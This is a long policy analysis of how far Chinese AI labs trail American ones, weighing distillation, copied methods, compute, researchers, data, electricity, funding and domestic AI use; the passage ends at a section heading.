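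Ho tentatively guesses from this evidence that distillation can save several times the compute, but not ten times. At 3.25 months per doubling, a twofold saving equals about three months and a sixfold saving more than eight. IFP's fourfold saving falls between them, at 6.5 months. A range of three to eight months reflects the evidence better than that single figure.

### What American companies have detected

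In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it judged to be attempts at distillation. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and focused on agentic coding. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) called Anthropic's report the most detailed of those released by the three leading American companies.

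The numbers in September were much larger. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone, and more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese companies. The same month, three American agencies (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction. They also dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation.

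The February and September reports cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation, so the elevenfold rise between them doesn't show that distillation grew elevenfold. The counts also don't measure how many months of progress the labs gained. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, judged the likely effect of the February campaigns "very mixed". He wrote that concentrated use of a strong model can greatly improve a rival in one area, but that most distillation is fairly harmless work, such as refining existing data, which many companies' models can do.

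Chinese models' strengths offer some support for a larger effect. ChinaTalk points out that the biggest campaigns targeted software engineering, where Chinese models are also closest to American ones. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since it is stronger at coding than at advanced mathematics. But Chinese labs would have concentrated on coding anyway, because customers pay well for it and software can check code automatically. Hindustan Times adds that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. A model can pick up that habit from chatbot answers on the web, even if its developer collected nothing from Anthropic or OpenAI.

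ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and countered that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", while the foreign ministry told Washington to stop smearing China. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs also deny that distillation explains their advances. Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to an American official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

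The countercharge has some basis. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Kimi's weights are public, so this differs from covertly harvesting a closed model, but it does mean American labs can learn from Chinese models too.

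A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents, reported in The Straits Times, found that Chinese companies have built software to automate distillation and that Beijing encourages the practice as a way to bring cheap AI into factories. This is good evidence that distillation is common, but weaker evidence about the American lead, because most of the work is on small, specialised models.

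### Methods, second-hand data and leaks

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers returning from America, and research help from American models. Smuggled chips are already included in the compute ratio, so treating them as a gain from following would count them twice. Nobody has published a credible estimate of how many months Chinese labs gain from any of the others, except distillation.

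Copying methods could save a lab a lot of research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to finding out what works, and a follower who already knows can skip part of that search. Ho gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute.

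Sometimes the useful information is just that an approach is worth pursuing. AI Under Heaven cites a source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. DeepSeek had been looking for an ambitious project and had considered nuclear fusion and air taxis.

Still, Chinese labs have had to pay for their own research despite copying American ones. Ho points out that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would make further progress in that time.

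Training data gets cheaper with age. American labs pay a premium for the newest specialised datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic marking. Some months later, sellers often offer the same material to more buyers for much less. Partly for this reason, ChinaTalk expects the total gain from following to exceed 6.5 months, but its example of a lab paying a tenth of the price is hypothetical.

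Theft is harder to model. IFP believes that well-resourced states can already steal an AI model's weights and that AI companies can't prevent it. Stolen weights could eliminate the American lead in a day, while ordinary leaks of research ideas might reduce it only a little each month. Theft is therefore better treated as a separate event with some probability than averaged into the yearly gain.

### Who benefits more

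Ho proposes a test for all these explanations: a technique narrows the gap only if it helps labs with little compute more than labs with a lot. If a new algorithm doubles everyone's efficiency, a lab with ten times as much compute keeps its tenfold advantage.

Ingenuity doesn't easily explain how Chinese labs keep up with American ones. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute and grades each answer against others to the same question. These are real advances, and AI Under Heaven credits Chinese labs with leading the world in efficiency research. Scarce chips may also push researchers towards such ideas. But DeepSeek published them, so American labs can use them too. American labs also have more compute for experiments and pay better. Junior researchers at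 OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI produced the transformer (the design behind modern language models), the scaling laws and the first reasoning models.

Copying methods is somewhat more clearly an advantage of following, though American labs also copy methods from Chinese ones. Distillation is the clearest such advantage, because a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

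Ho's test is a good way to judge whether a poor lab can overcome its disadvantage, but it can miss something that matters for pacing. Two labs may be equally good at copying each other, but the follower still gains more if the leader has made more discoveries, and it loses more if the leader slows down.

### The case that distillation is oversold

Part of the case that Chinese labs gain little from following American ones rests on how reasoning models are trained. Labs use distilled examples mainly early in training, to teach the model the basics of working through a problem. The biggest gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where the model learns from its own attempts and another model's solutions are of little use. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 without any worked examples. It was less efficient and its output was odd, but it learned to reason.

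By this account, the hard part is building varied practice tasks, grading them reliably and keeping the system running across thousands of chips, none of which a lab can get by asking Claude questions. Ho, citing Lambert, agrees that Chinese labs probably still have to do this training themselves.

Chinese labs could also replace much of the distilled data. American labs pay mathematicians, doctors and other experts to write out solutions, and China has plenty of such experts. Hiring them would be slower and more expensive than querying a model, which is presumably why Chinese labs don't do more of it. This is a strong argument against the idea that Chinese progress would stop without distillation, but a weaker one against IFP's estimate, since higher costs and slower data collection could add several months to the gap.

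Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks independent Chinese labs distil because they are short of good data, while labs inside large technology companies have less need to because they can draw on data from the rest of the business. But a company with abundant data about shoppers can still want examples of expert programming. Xu says "certainly not all" Chinese labs distil. Part of his evidence was that Anthropic hadn't caught any of the big companies doing it, but Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the largest campaign of all.

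ByteDance fits Xu's account better. Its ban on distilling other companies' models shows that one of China's richest labs thinks it can manage without distillation, though a startup might not be able to. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some labs distilled from Claude to move faster because they were short of both chips and good data. In July 2024, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng warned that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original.

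### If algorithms have mattered more than chips

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better results from the same compute, has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

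This makes the original puzzle smaller. Pretraining a model on the scale of Kimi K3 takes a little over 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so those Claude models used less than five times as much. At IFP's rate, a fivefold difference corresponds to about 7.5 months, which would explain the whole measured gap without any distillation. The comparison is rough because the K3 figure leaves out the later stages of training, but including them would only narrow the difference in compute.

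The rest of the 16-fold advantage goes to serving customers and running experiments. Labs use experiments to find better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Yet Chinese labs keep up with American methods while running far fewer experiments, and an obvious explanation is that they copy those methods.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose algorithms make compute *a* times as effective each year and the supply of compute grows *c*-fold. A follower has 1/*R* of the leader's compute and adopts the leader's methods *d* months late. It will then trail by

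$$\text{lag in months} = \frac{12\ln R + d\ln a}{\ln a + \ln c}$$

"A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If compute also grows 2.2-fold a year and the follower gets every method at once, a 16-fold compute disadvantage puts it 13 months behind, as IFP estimated. IFP's policy report suggests that efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the same disadvantage puts the follower only about 11 months behind, because everyone reaches a given level of capability sooner.

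With sixfold progress, each month that a Chinese lab takes to adopt new methods adds about 0.7 months to its lag. If copying lets the lab adopt them after three months instead of twelve, it shortens the lag by more than six months. These delays are hypothetical, and nobody has measured how much labs gain from copying methods, but the example shows that they could gain as much as they do from distillation.

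The same equation shows how poorly we can estimate distillation's share from the evidence. With a delay of three months and a measured gap of seven, distillation has to supply about eight months if the relevant compute ratio is 16 to 1, but less than three if it is 5 to 1. We can't tell from Kaplan's statement which ratio to use, but the statement weakens any estimate that converts total chips directly into months. Labs acquired more compute and better algorithms in the same years, so anyone working from the historical record can easily credit one with gains that came from the other.

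### What the new defences could reveal

Anthropic and OpenAI are now running something close to an experiment by hiding their models' full reasoning and watching for attempts to harvest it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says that testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to less than 1 percent.

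Cutting harvesting by 99 percent rather than 90 percent could make an important difference. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. A 90 percent cut would leave a campaign of that size with 10 billion tokens, and a 99 percent cut would leave 1 billion. Anthropic can measure only the harvesting it knows about, and it expects attackers to adapt. Coding is harder to protect than mathematics because the customer has to receive the finished code.

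If distillation is worth six months, Chinese labs should start to fall further behind during 2027. Tom's Hardware already cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with the new defences, and a source partly blamed them for the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5. The effect of the defences will be hard to isolate, because American restrictions on rented chips began in November, within weeks of Anthropic's account of its new defences, and should slow many of the same labs.

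ByteDance may help to separate the effect of the chip rule from the effect of losing distillation. It rents many chips abroad, so the rule could affect it, but it has little distillation to lose if it obeys its own ban on the practice. If its Doubao models keep pace with the frontier while DeepSeek's and Zhipu's fall behind, losing distillation is the more likely explanation. If they all fall behind together, the chips will look more important.

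## Researchers, data, electricity and money

A lab also needs people, data, power and money, and many who expect China to catch up think it is strong in the first three. *The Weakest Link*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that AI is only as strong as its weakest input, and that China may have the advantage in energy, data and talent. But if chips are China's weakest input, extra researchers, data, power or money will help a lab only if it can use them without more chips.

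### Researchers

China has far more AI researchers than the United States, but its lead is much smaller among authors at NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. Digital Science, a research data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced about 40 percent of the 2025 NeurIPS authors and compared them with those from 2022, classifying researchers by the country of their undergraduate degree.

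| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that the 2025 shares represent about 4,100 people in China and 3,500 in the United States. The count probably understates American strength at the frontier, because the leading American labs publish little of their best work, while Chinese labs publish more. Many researchers at the American labs may therefore not appear among conference authors.

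*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) presents evidence against a brain drain from the US to China. It updates a sample of 675 NeurIPS authors from 2019, 100 of whom had Chinese undergraduate degrees and worked at US institutions. In 2025, 87 of those 100 were still at US institutions, ten worked for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share that moved to China could be anywhere from about 6 to 17 percent.

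The study follows people who were already in America in 2019, so it can't show how many younger researchers have left since or never came. An analysis by The Economist, reported in The Business Times' *归国者*, found that the share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. Both results can be right, because The Economist looked at a new set of authors each time, including recent graduates.

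Senior researchers are also returning more often. Recruiters counted more than thirty who moved from the United States to China in the year to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026). That is still few compared with the number of top researchers of Chinese origin in America. Qian puts their share of top researchers there at 35.7 percent, which would be about 1,250 people in Carnegie's sample alone.

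But even a few people can make a large difference. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, founded Moonshot. Wu Yonghui, who helped develop Google's Gemini models, now heads research for ByteDance's AI arm, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist. Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning for Gemini, joined Alibaba in January 2026. People like these know which methods worked and which failed, so they can save their new employers months of experiments.

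Reports differ on pay. Qian puts salaries at Chinese labs at roughly an eighth of those at American labs, but Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* reports that some Chinese companies let headhunters match or exceed Silicon Valley pay. The Business Times gives 2 to 3 million yuan a year (roughly $300,000 to $440,000) for technical management jobs at leading Chinese companies. These figures probably describe different people, since headhunters are bidding for a few stars rather than for most of a lab's staff.

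Chinese labs can also do without returnees. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could establish, 53.5 percent had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Hoover also found that 70.3 percent of the internationally mobile researchers had ended up in China, which it treats as an American failure to retain talent. But a sample drawn from DeepSeek's papers consists mostly of people who chose to work in China, so it can't show what share of all American-trained researchers go back.

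DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian. This may be partly a result of scarce chips rather than a separate handicap. If DeepSeek also had about a sixteenth of Anthropic's compute, the ratio often quoted for leading labs, the two companies had similar compute per employee. With ten times as many people and no more chips, DeepSeek would have a tenth as much compute for each researcher.

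The United States hosts five to seven times as much compute as China and has slightly fewer elite researchers, so it has six to eight times as much compute per elite researcher. Qian thinks this is one reason Chinese researchers stay in America, where they are freer to try new ideas. As AI systems take over more of the research, chips will increasingly substitute for researchers.

More researchers are therefore unlikely to change the lead much within two years. Researchers who leave American labs are more likely to affect it through the know-how they bring, and an American slowdown could lead more of them to leave. American labs attract people with plentiful chips and early access to frontier research, and a lab that cut its capability research would have less of both to offer. Nobody has estimated how many researchers would leave, or how many months of progress their know-how would be worth.

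### Data

ARI argues that China can collect more raw data than the United States. China has over a billion internet users, more than 700 million surveillance cameras and about five copyright lawsuits over AI training, compared with at least 47 in the United States. Many Chinese websites block foreign visitors, while Chinese companies can read most American ones.

However, little of this helps a lab train a frontier model. Qian points out that only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, and that platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Chinese companies also have little incentive to share data with each other. Labs in both countries therefore pretrain on largely the same, mostly Western, web data. Guo and Xu (2026) even argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* that America has the advantage in text, because most scientific and technical publications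 are in English.

Raw text has also become a smaller part of the problem. Qian quotes SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026, while post-training's share would reach 55 percent. Pretraining compute may still have grown in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, and 7 percent of the second figure is more than 67 percent of the first.

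A lab can build coding practice tasks for post-training from public software projects. It finds a past correction with tests that fail before the correction and pass after it, then gives the model the faulty version and rewards it when the tests pass. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a SemiAnalysis article (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), describes an automated pipeline that produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, a code-sharing site.

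Tasks from other professions take more human work. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes how Mercor, an American data company, assembled 256 bankers, lawyers, consultants and other professionals to build one set of tests. They averaged nearly 13 years' experience, and each spent five to ten days building simulated firms with files and working software. Even a convincing copy of a workplace chat program costs about $300,000.

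China has few companies that supply training data. Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to America's, so the labs build much of their training material themselves, according to bayesiansapien (2026), a blog that summarised his account. Dagher cites reporting that the top six Chinese labs also spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies. Kourabi and Patel believe that purchased training environments played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, though they don't measure the effect.

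They also estimated in January that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending only about 5 percent as much compute on post-training as on pretraining. This is weaker evidence than it seems that Chinese developers are behind, because they put the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at under 5 percent when it launched.

Specialised data could widen or narrow the lead within two years. Dagher wants Washington to ban its sale to Chinese developers by extending an existing rule on bulk personal data. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on chatbot access, because each vendor has only a handful of large customers. But labs can keep using environments they have already bought, so a ban would mainly affect future models. Chinese investors are also trying to set up domestic suppliers. If they succeed and Chinese labs have enough compute, Kourabi and Patel expect the labs to shift to reinforcement learning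 much faster.

A slowdown without a ban could help Chinese labs. If American labs cut their capability research, they would probably order fewer new environments, and their suppliers would have a reason to look for customers in China.

### Electricity

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but American data centres use more electricity than Chinese ones. ARI puts their 2024 consumption at 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in the United States (an average of 21 to 26 gigawatts) and 140 terawatt-hours in China (16 gigawatts). Data centres therefore use about a third as large a share of the electricity supply in China as in the United States, so China has more room to expand them.

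Whether it can use that room depends on the number of chips:

$$\text{usable compute} = \min\left(C,\ \frac{P}{w}\right)$$

Here *C* is the stock of chips in H100-equivalents, *P* is the power available for them, and *w* is the power each H100-equivalent needs.

Chips limit China's AI computing more tightly than electricity does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for its 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China would need 2 gigawatts. If Chinese chips were half as efficient, the total would be 4 gigawatts, a quarter of the average power that Chinese data centres used in 2024.

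Qian reaches the same conclusion, partly because industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity and China has less electricity per person than America. Neither fact matters much here, because a few gigawatts for AI would be a tiny part of China's power system.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. At an illustrative price of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, an H100-equivalent uses about 9 cents' worth an hour. Epoch AI assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, so even free electricity would save only 3 to 6 percent of that price. Cheap power can still offset the inefficiency of chips when they are plentiful. A chip that needs twice as much electricity for the same work costs no more to power if electricity is half the price.

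America may run short of power before China does. It has received 72 percent of past AI compute. If it received the same share of Nvidia's projected 2026 output, the new chips would need about 18 gigawatts, assuming they used as much power per unit of compute as OpenAI did in 2025. That is nearly as much as all American data centres used on average in 2024, although newer chips need less power for the same work. Over the next two years, electricity is more likely to slow American labs than to speed up Chinese ones.

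### Money

American labs are far richer than Chinese labs. The China AI Atlas, a database from Tech Buzz China, compares companies' annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) with their value as of about June 2026. Its figures come from company statements, press reports and estimates. Of the Chinese labs it tracks, only Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax have audited revenue.

| Company | Annualised revenue | Valuation | Valuation divided by revenue |
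|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $47 billion | About $965 billion | 21 |
| OpenAI | About $25 billion | About $852 billion | 34 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | $300 million to $500 million | $64.9 billion | 130 to 216 |
| Moonshot | More than $200 million | About $20 billion | About 100 |
| MiniMax | More than $150 million | $18.7 billion | About 124 |

Together the three Chinese startups earn about 1 percent as much as the two American companies. 80,000 Hours puts the figure for China's six leading AI companies at about 10 percent, presumably because those six include technology giants. The Atlas lists Alibaba's AI business alone at about $4.9 billion.

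The difference in spending is just as large. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to clawdbytes (2026), a blog that summarised research by Epoch AI. The China AI Atlas lists about $3.9 billion raised by Moonshot over six months, at least $3.2 billion by StepFun, $2 billion by Zhipu, and a rumoured round of up to $7.35 billion for DeepSeek. OpenAI's 2026 compute budget is about three times these amounts combined. The comparison excludes the technology giants' own money and most Chinese state support.

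About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, so not all of its spending advances the frontier. But its customers help pay for the chips, and would keep doing so during a slowdown that limited only research. American labs' compute also has room to grow faster than the world's chip supply, because they could use a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

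Still, the November rule on rented chips limits the compute of a lab such as Moonshot much more than money does. At Epoch's assumed rental prices, $3.9 billion would rent 150,000 to 300,000 H800s for a year, well above the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, though prices may have risen since and Moonshot has other expenses. Moonshot has also been preparing to use its own chips. Epoch AI found a Moonshot job advertisement for someone to combine public cloud services with data centres that the company builds itself.

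If an American slowdown made Chinese labs look more likely to catch up, investors might give them more money. The labs could quickly use it to buy training data and hire researchers, but getting more chips would take longer. Funding could fall just as fast, because investors already value the Chinese startups at 100 times their revenue or more.

### If the contest lasts beyond 2030

The argument that talent and energy will decide the outcome is stronger over a longer period. According to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, The Economist projects that China could have twice as many top AI researchers as the United States by 2028 if current trends continue. Digital Science found that 47 percent of China's leading AI researchers were still students, compared with 30 percent in the West, which means many of them will reach their most experienced years in the 2030s. InfoCom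 reports that the share of Tsinghua University engineers applying to American institutions fell from 50 percent before 2020 to 20 percent in 2026.

Electricity could become important at about the same time. Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If these need twice as much power as OpenAI's chips, they would take 27 to 40 gigawatts, about twice the average load of all Chinese data centres in 2024. A country that could build power stations and grid connections quickly would then have an advantage. ARI thinks China's central planning would let it do so faster than America.

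Both arguments depend on China first making enough chips. The talent argument also assumes that human researchers will still be scarce and valuable, which is doubtful if AI systems are doing most AI research by then. The energy argument is stronger, since those systems would need more power, but America also has several years to build power stations.

Guo and Xu expect a shortage of money to hold China back in the long run. Weak demand and falling prices limit what Chinese companies can earn from AI, and the government has borrowed heavily to pay for its ambitions in AI and chips. Their broader claim that no industrial revolution has begun outside democratic capitalism rests on very few cases. But their focus on the long run makes sense, because a lab that depends on investors and the state can more easily survive two years of low revenue than ten.

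## How AI is deployed in China and whether that speeds frontier research

People in China already use AI heavily, about 500 trillion tokens a day by one official count. Chinese labs would depend less on investors if their models earned more, but heavy use doesn't necessarily bring in money or help a lab build a better model. Users may pay nothing, run the model on their own machines, or tie up chips that researchers wanted. The effect depends on whether the use comes from consumers and companies paying for AI services in China, factories and government offices adopting AI, or people elsewhere downloading Chinese models.

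### Chatbots and other AI services

More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using generative AI at the end of June 2026, according to official figures in Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026). ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while 80,000 Hours notes that ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users.

Chinese officials prefer to measure AI use in tokens. The head of the National Data Administration said that daily use rose from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, but *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* (Zhang, 2026) found no independent data to check this. *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (Global Times, 2026) cites a state research institute's later figure of about 500 trillion a day for June, nearly four times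 the December level. That implies at least 125 trillion a day in December, but the Data Administration had reported 100 trillion. The two bodies may be counting different things, so it isn't safe to combine their figures into one growth curve.

Token counts also measure how much work the AI does, regardless of that work's value to the user. Making a short drama with AI can take far more tokens than drafting an article.

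As a rough check, revenue implies that most of this use is free or very cheap. China's six leading AI companies together earn about $7 billion a year, around a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Spread over 500 trillion tokens a day, that is about a quarter of a yuan per million tokens, though the true average is uncertain because other companies process some of the tokens. Alibaba charges far more for its Qwen3.8-Max model, at 12 yuan per million input tokens and 36 yuan per million output tokens (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*).

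### Industry, government and the AI Plus targets

The Chinese government wants AI in nearly every part of the economy. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) reports that the government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent "penetration" of AI-native smart devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It is unclear what "penetration" means, according to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site relaying a Foreign Policy article. If it means the share of people who use generative AI, China is already past 50 percent. If it means the share of manufacturers, official figures put larger firms at just over 30 percent. A phone with a built-in assistant might count even if its owner never uses the assistant. The targets show what officials want from companies but are a poor forecast of how much AI those companies will use.

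Current adoption is hard to measure too. The consultancy IDC estimated that nearly half of Chinese industrial companies had adopted specialised models or agents by mid-2025, well above the official figure for 2026. Adoption probably didn't fall in between, so the definitions must differ. Neither number measures how much of a company's work involves AI. One company in Guangdong uses images from smart cameras to train a quality-control model and saves a little over $140,000 a year. It would count as an adopter, and so would a carmaker that had redesigned all its plants around AI.

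After DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, many businesses and government bodies connected it to their internal systems. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes much of this adoption as a fad.

Minval reports that Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and that China made 12,800 humanoid robots, about 90 percent of world output. These figures are strong evidence of manufacturing capacity but little evidence about frontier AI, because most industrial robots repeat programmed movements.

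### Chinese models abroad

Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Hugging Face figures cited in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026). But automated systems may download the same model repeatedly, and a download of a tiny experimental model counts as much as a download of a flagship.

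Another common measure is the ranking of models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In mid-September, seven of its nine most popular models were Chinese. The ranking leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, though Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* treats an earlier version of it as a measure of global use.

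EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) has the same problem on a larger scale. It reports 166 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 14 trillion for American models in the last full week of November. But China alone was using about 3,500 trillion a week in June, so these figures can cover only a small part of the world's use. The Chinese total also rose 49 percent in one week while the American total fell 27 percent, which suggests that a few heavy users or a price promotion can change the totals.

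Other claims change as people repeat them. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter article, attributes to a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz an estimate that 80 percent of American startups build on Chinese models. *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI* (Thorbecke) gives a much narrower version, in which about 80 percent of the companies that pitch to the firm and use open-source AI build on Chinese models. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) says Chinese models went from 1 to 30 percent of "global AI workloads" in about a year, but nobody can observe all those workloads because much open-model use happens on private machines.

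Named products are better evidence that Chinese models matter abroad, though the models' share of world use is unknown. Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 uses DeepSeek V3 as its base, and Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion model uses Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 partly on Kimi K2.5.

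### Serving users takes chips from research

What a lab gets from each kind of use depends mainly on who runs the model.

| Kind of use | Revenue for the lab | Data for the lab | Lab's compute used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Paid access to a model the lab hosts | Yes | Sometimes, depending on the contract | Yes |
| Downloaded model on a customer's machines | None directly | None, unless the customer shares it | None |
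| Specialised factory model | Some, if the lab built it | Mostly stays with the factory | Little |

At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen, said that meeting delivery requirements consumes "the vast majority" of his team's compute, while American labs put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. The quotation comes from ChinaTalk's translation of the discussion, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Lin gave no percentage, and Alibaba has more cloud customers to serve than a startup does.

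American labs also serve users, and OpenAI used about half its compute to do so in 2025. But American labs have far more compute left over for research. For example, if an American lab has 1.6 million H100-equivalents and uses half for research, while a Chinese lab has 100,000 and uses a fifth, the American lab has 16 times as much compute in total but 40 times as much for research.

It is uncertain how much of China's computing power goes to serving users. At the speeds that Tech Buzz China estimated for Huawei's chips, serving 500 trillion tokens a day would take about 330,000 chips if every request went to DeepSeek's small V4 Flash, or 1.2 million if every request went to V4 Pro. Counting each chip as half an H100, that is between 6 and 21 percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's spring count. Real systems are slower, and if chips averaged a third of those speeds, the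 share would be between 18 and 62 percent. China may therefore have enough chips to serve users today, but it could run short soon if use keeps growing faster than models become more efficient.

Official data on the split between training and inference are less useful because they measure data volume, and an exabyte of stored video needs a very different amount of chip time from an exabyte of code. *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025* (Tang, 2026) reports that China used more data for inference than for training for the first time in 2025, with inference accounting for 101 of 199 exabytes.

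DeepSeek has used prices to keep customers from using too much of its chip capacity. According to the leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng told investors that the company first priced V4 high because it feared too much demand, then cut the price to a quarter of that level. The average price of Chinese models also doubled between late 2025 and 2026 while use tripled. A chip shortage would produce this pattern, although customers may instead have been paying for better models.

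Serving customers doesn't reduce a lab's research one for one, because the lab can use chips that are poorly suited to pretraining, such as Nvidia's H20. It still displaces some post-training, which can run on the same chips.

The compute a lab uses to serve users is also a reserve it can draw on for research. If the lab cut the share of its compute that goes to users from 80 to 60 percent, it would immediately double its research compute without adding chips. It would lose customers and income, but during an American slowdown this would be the fastest way to get more research compute.

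### Whether revenue and data make up for the chips

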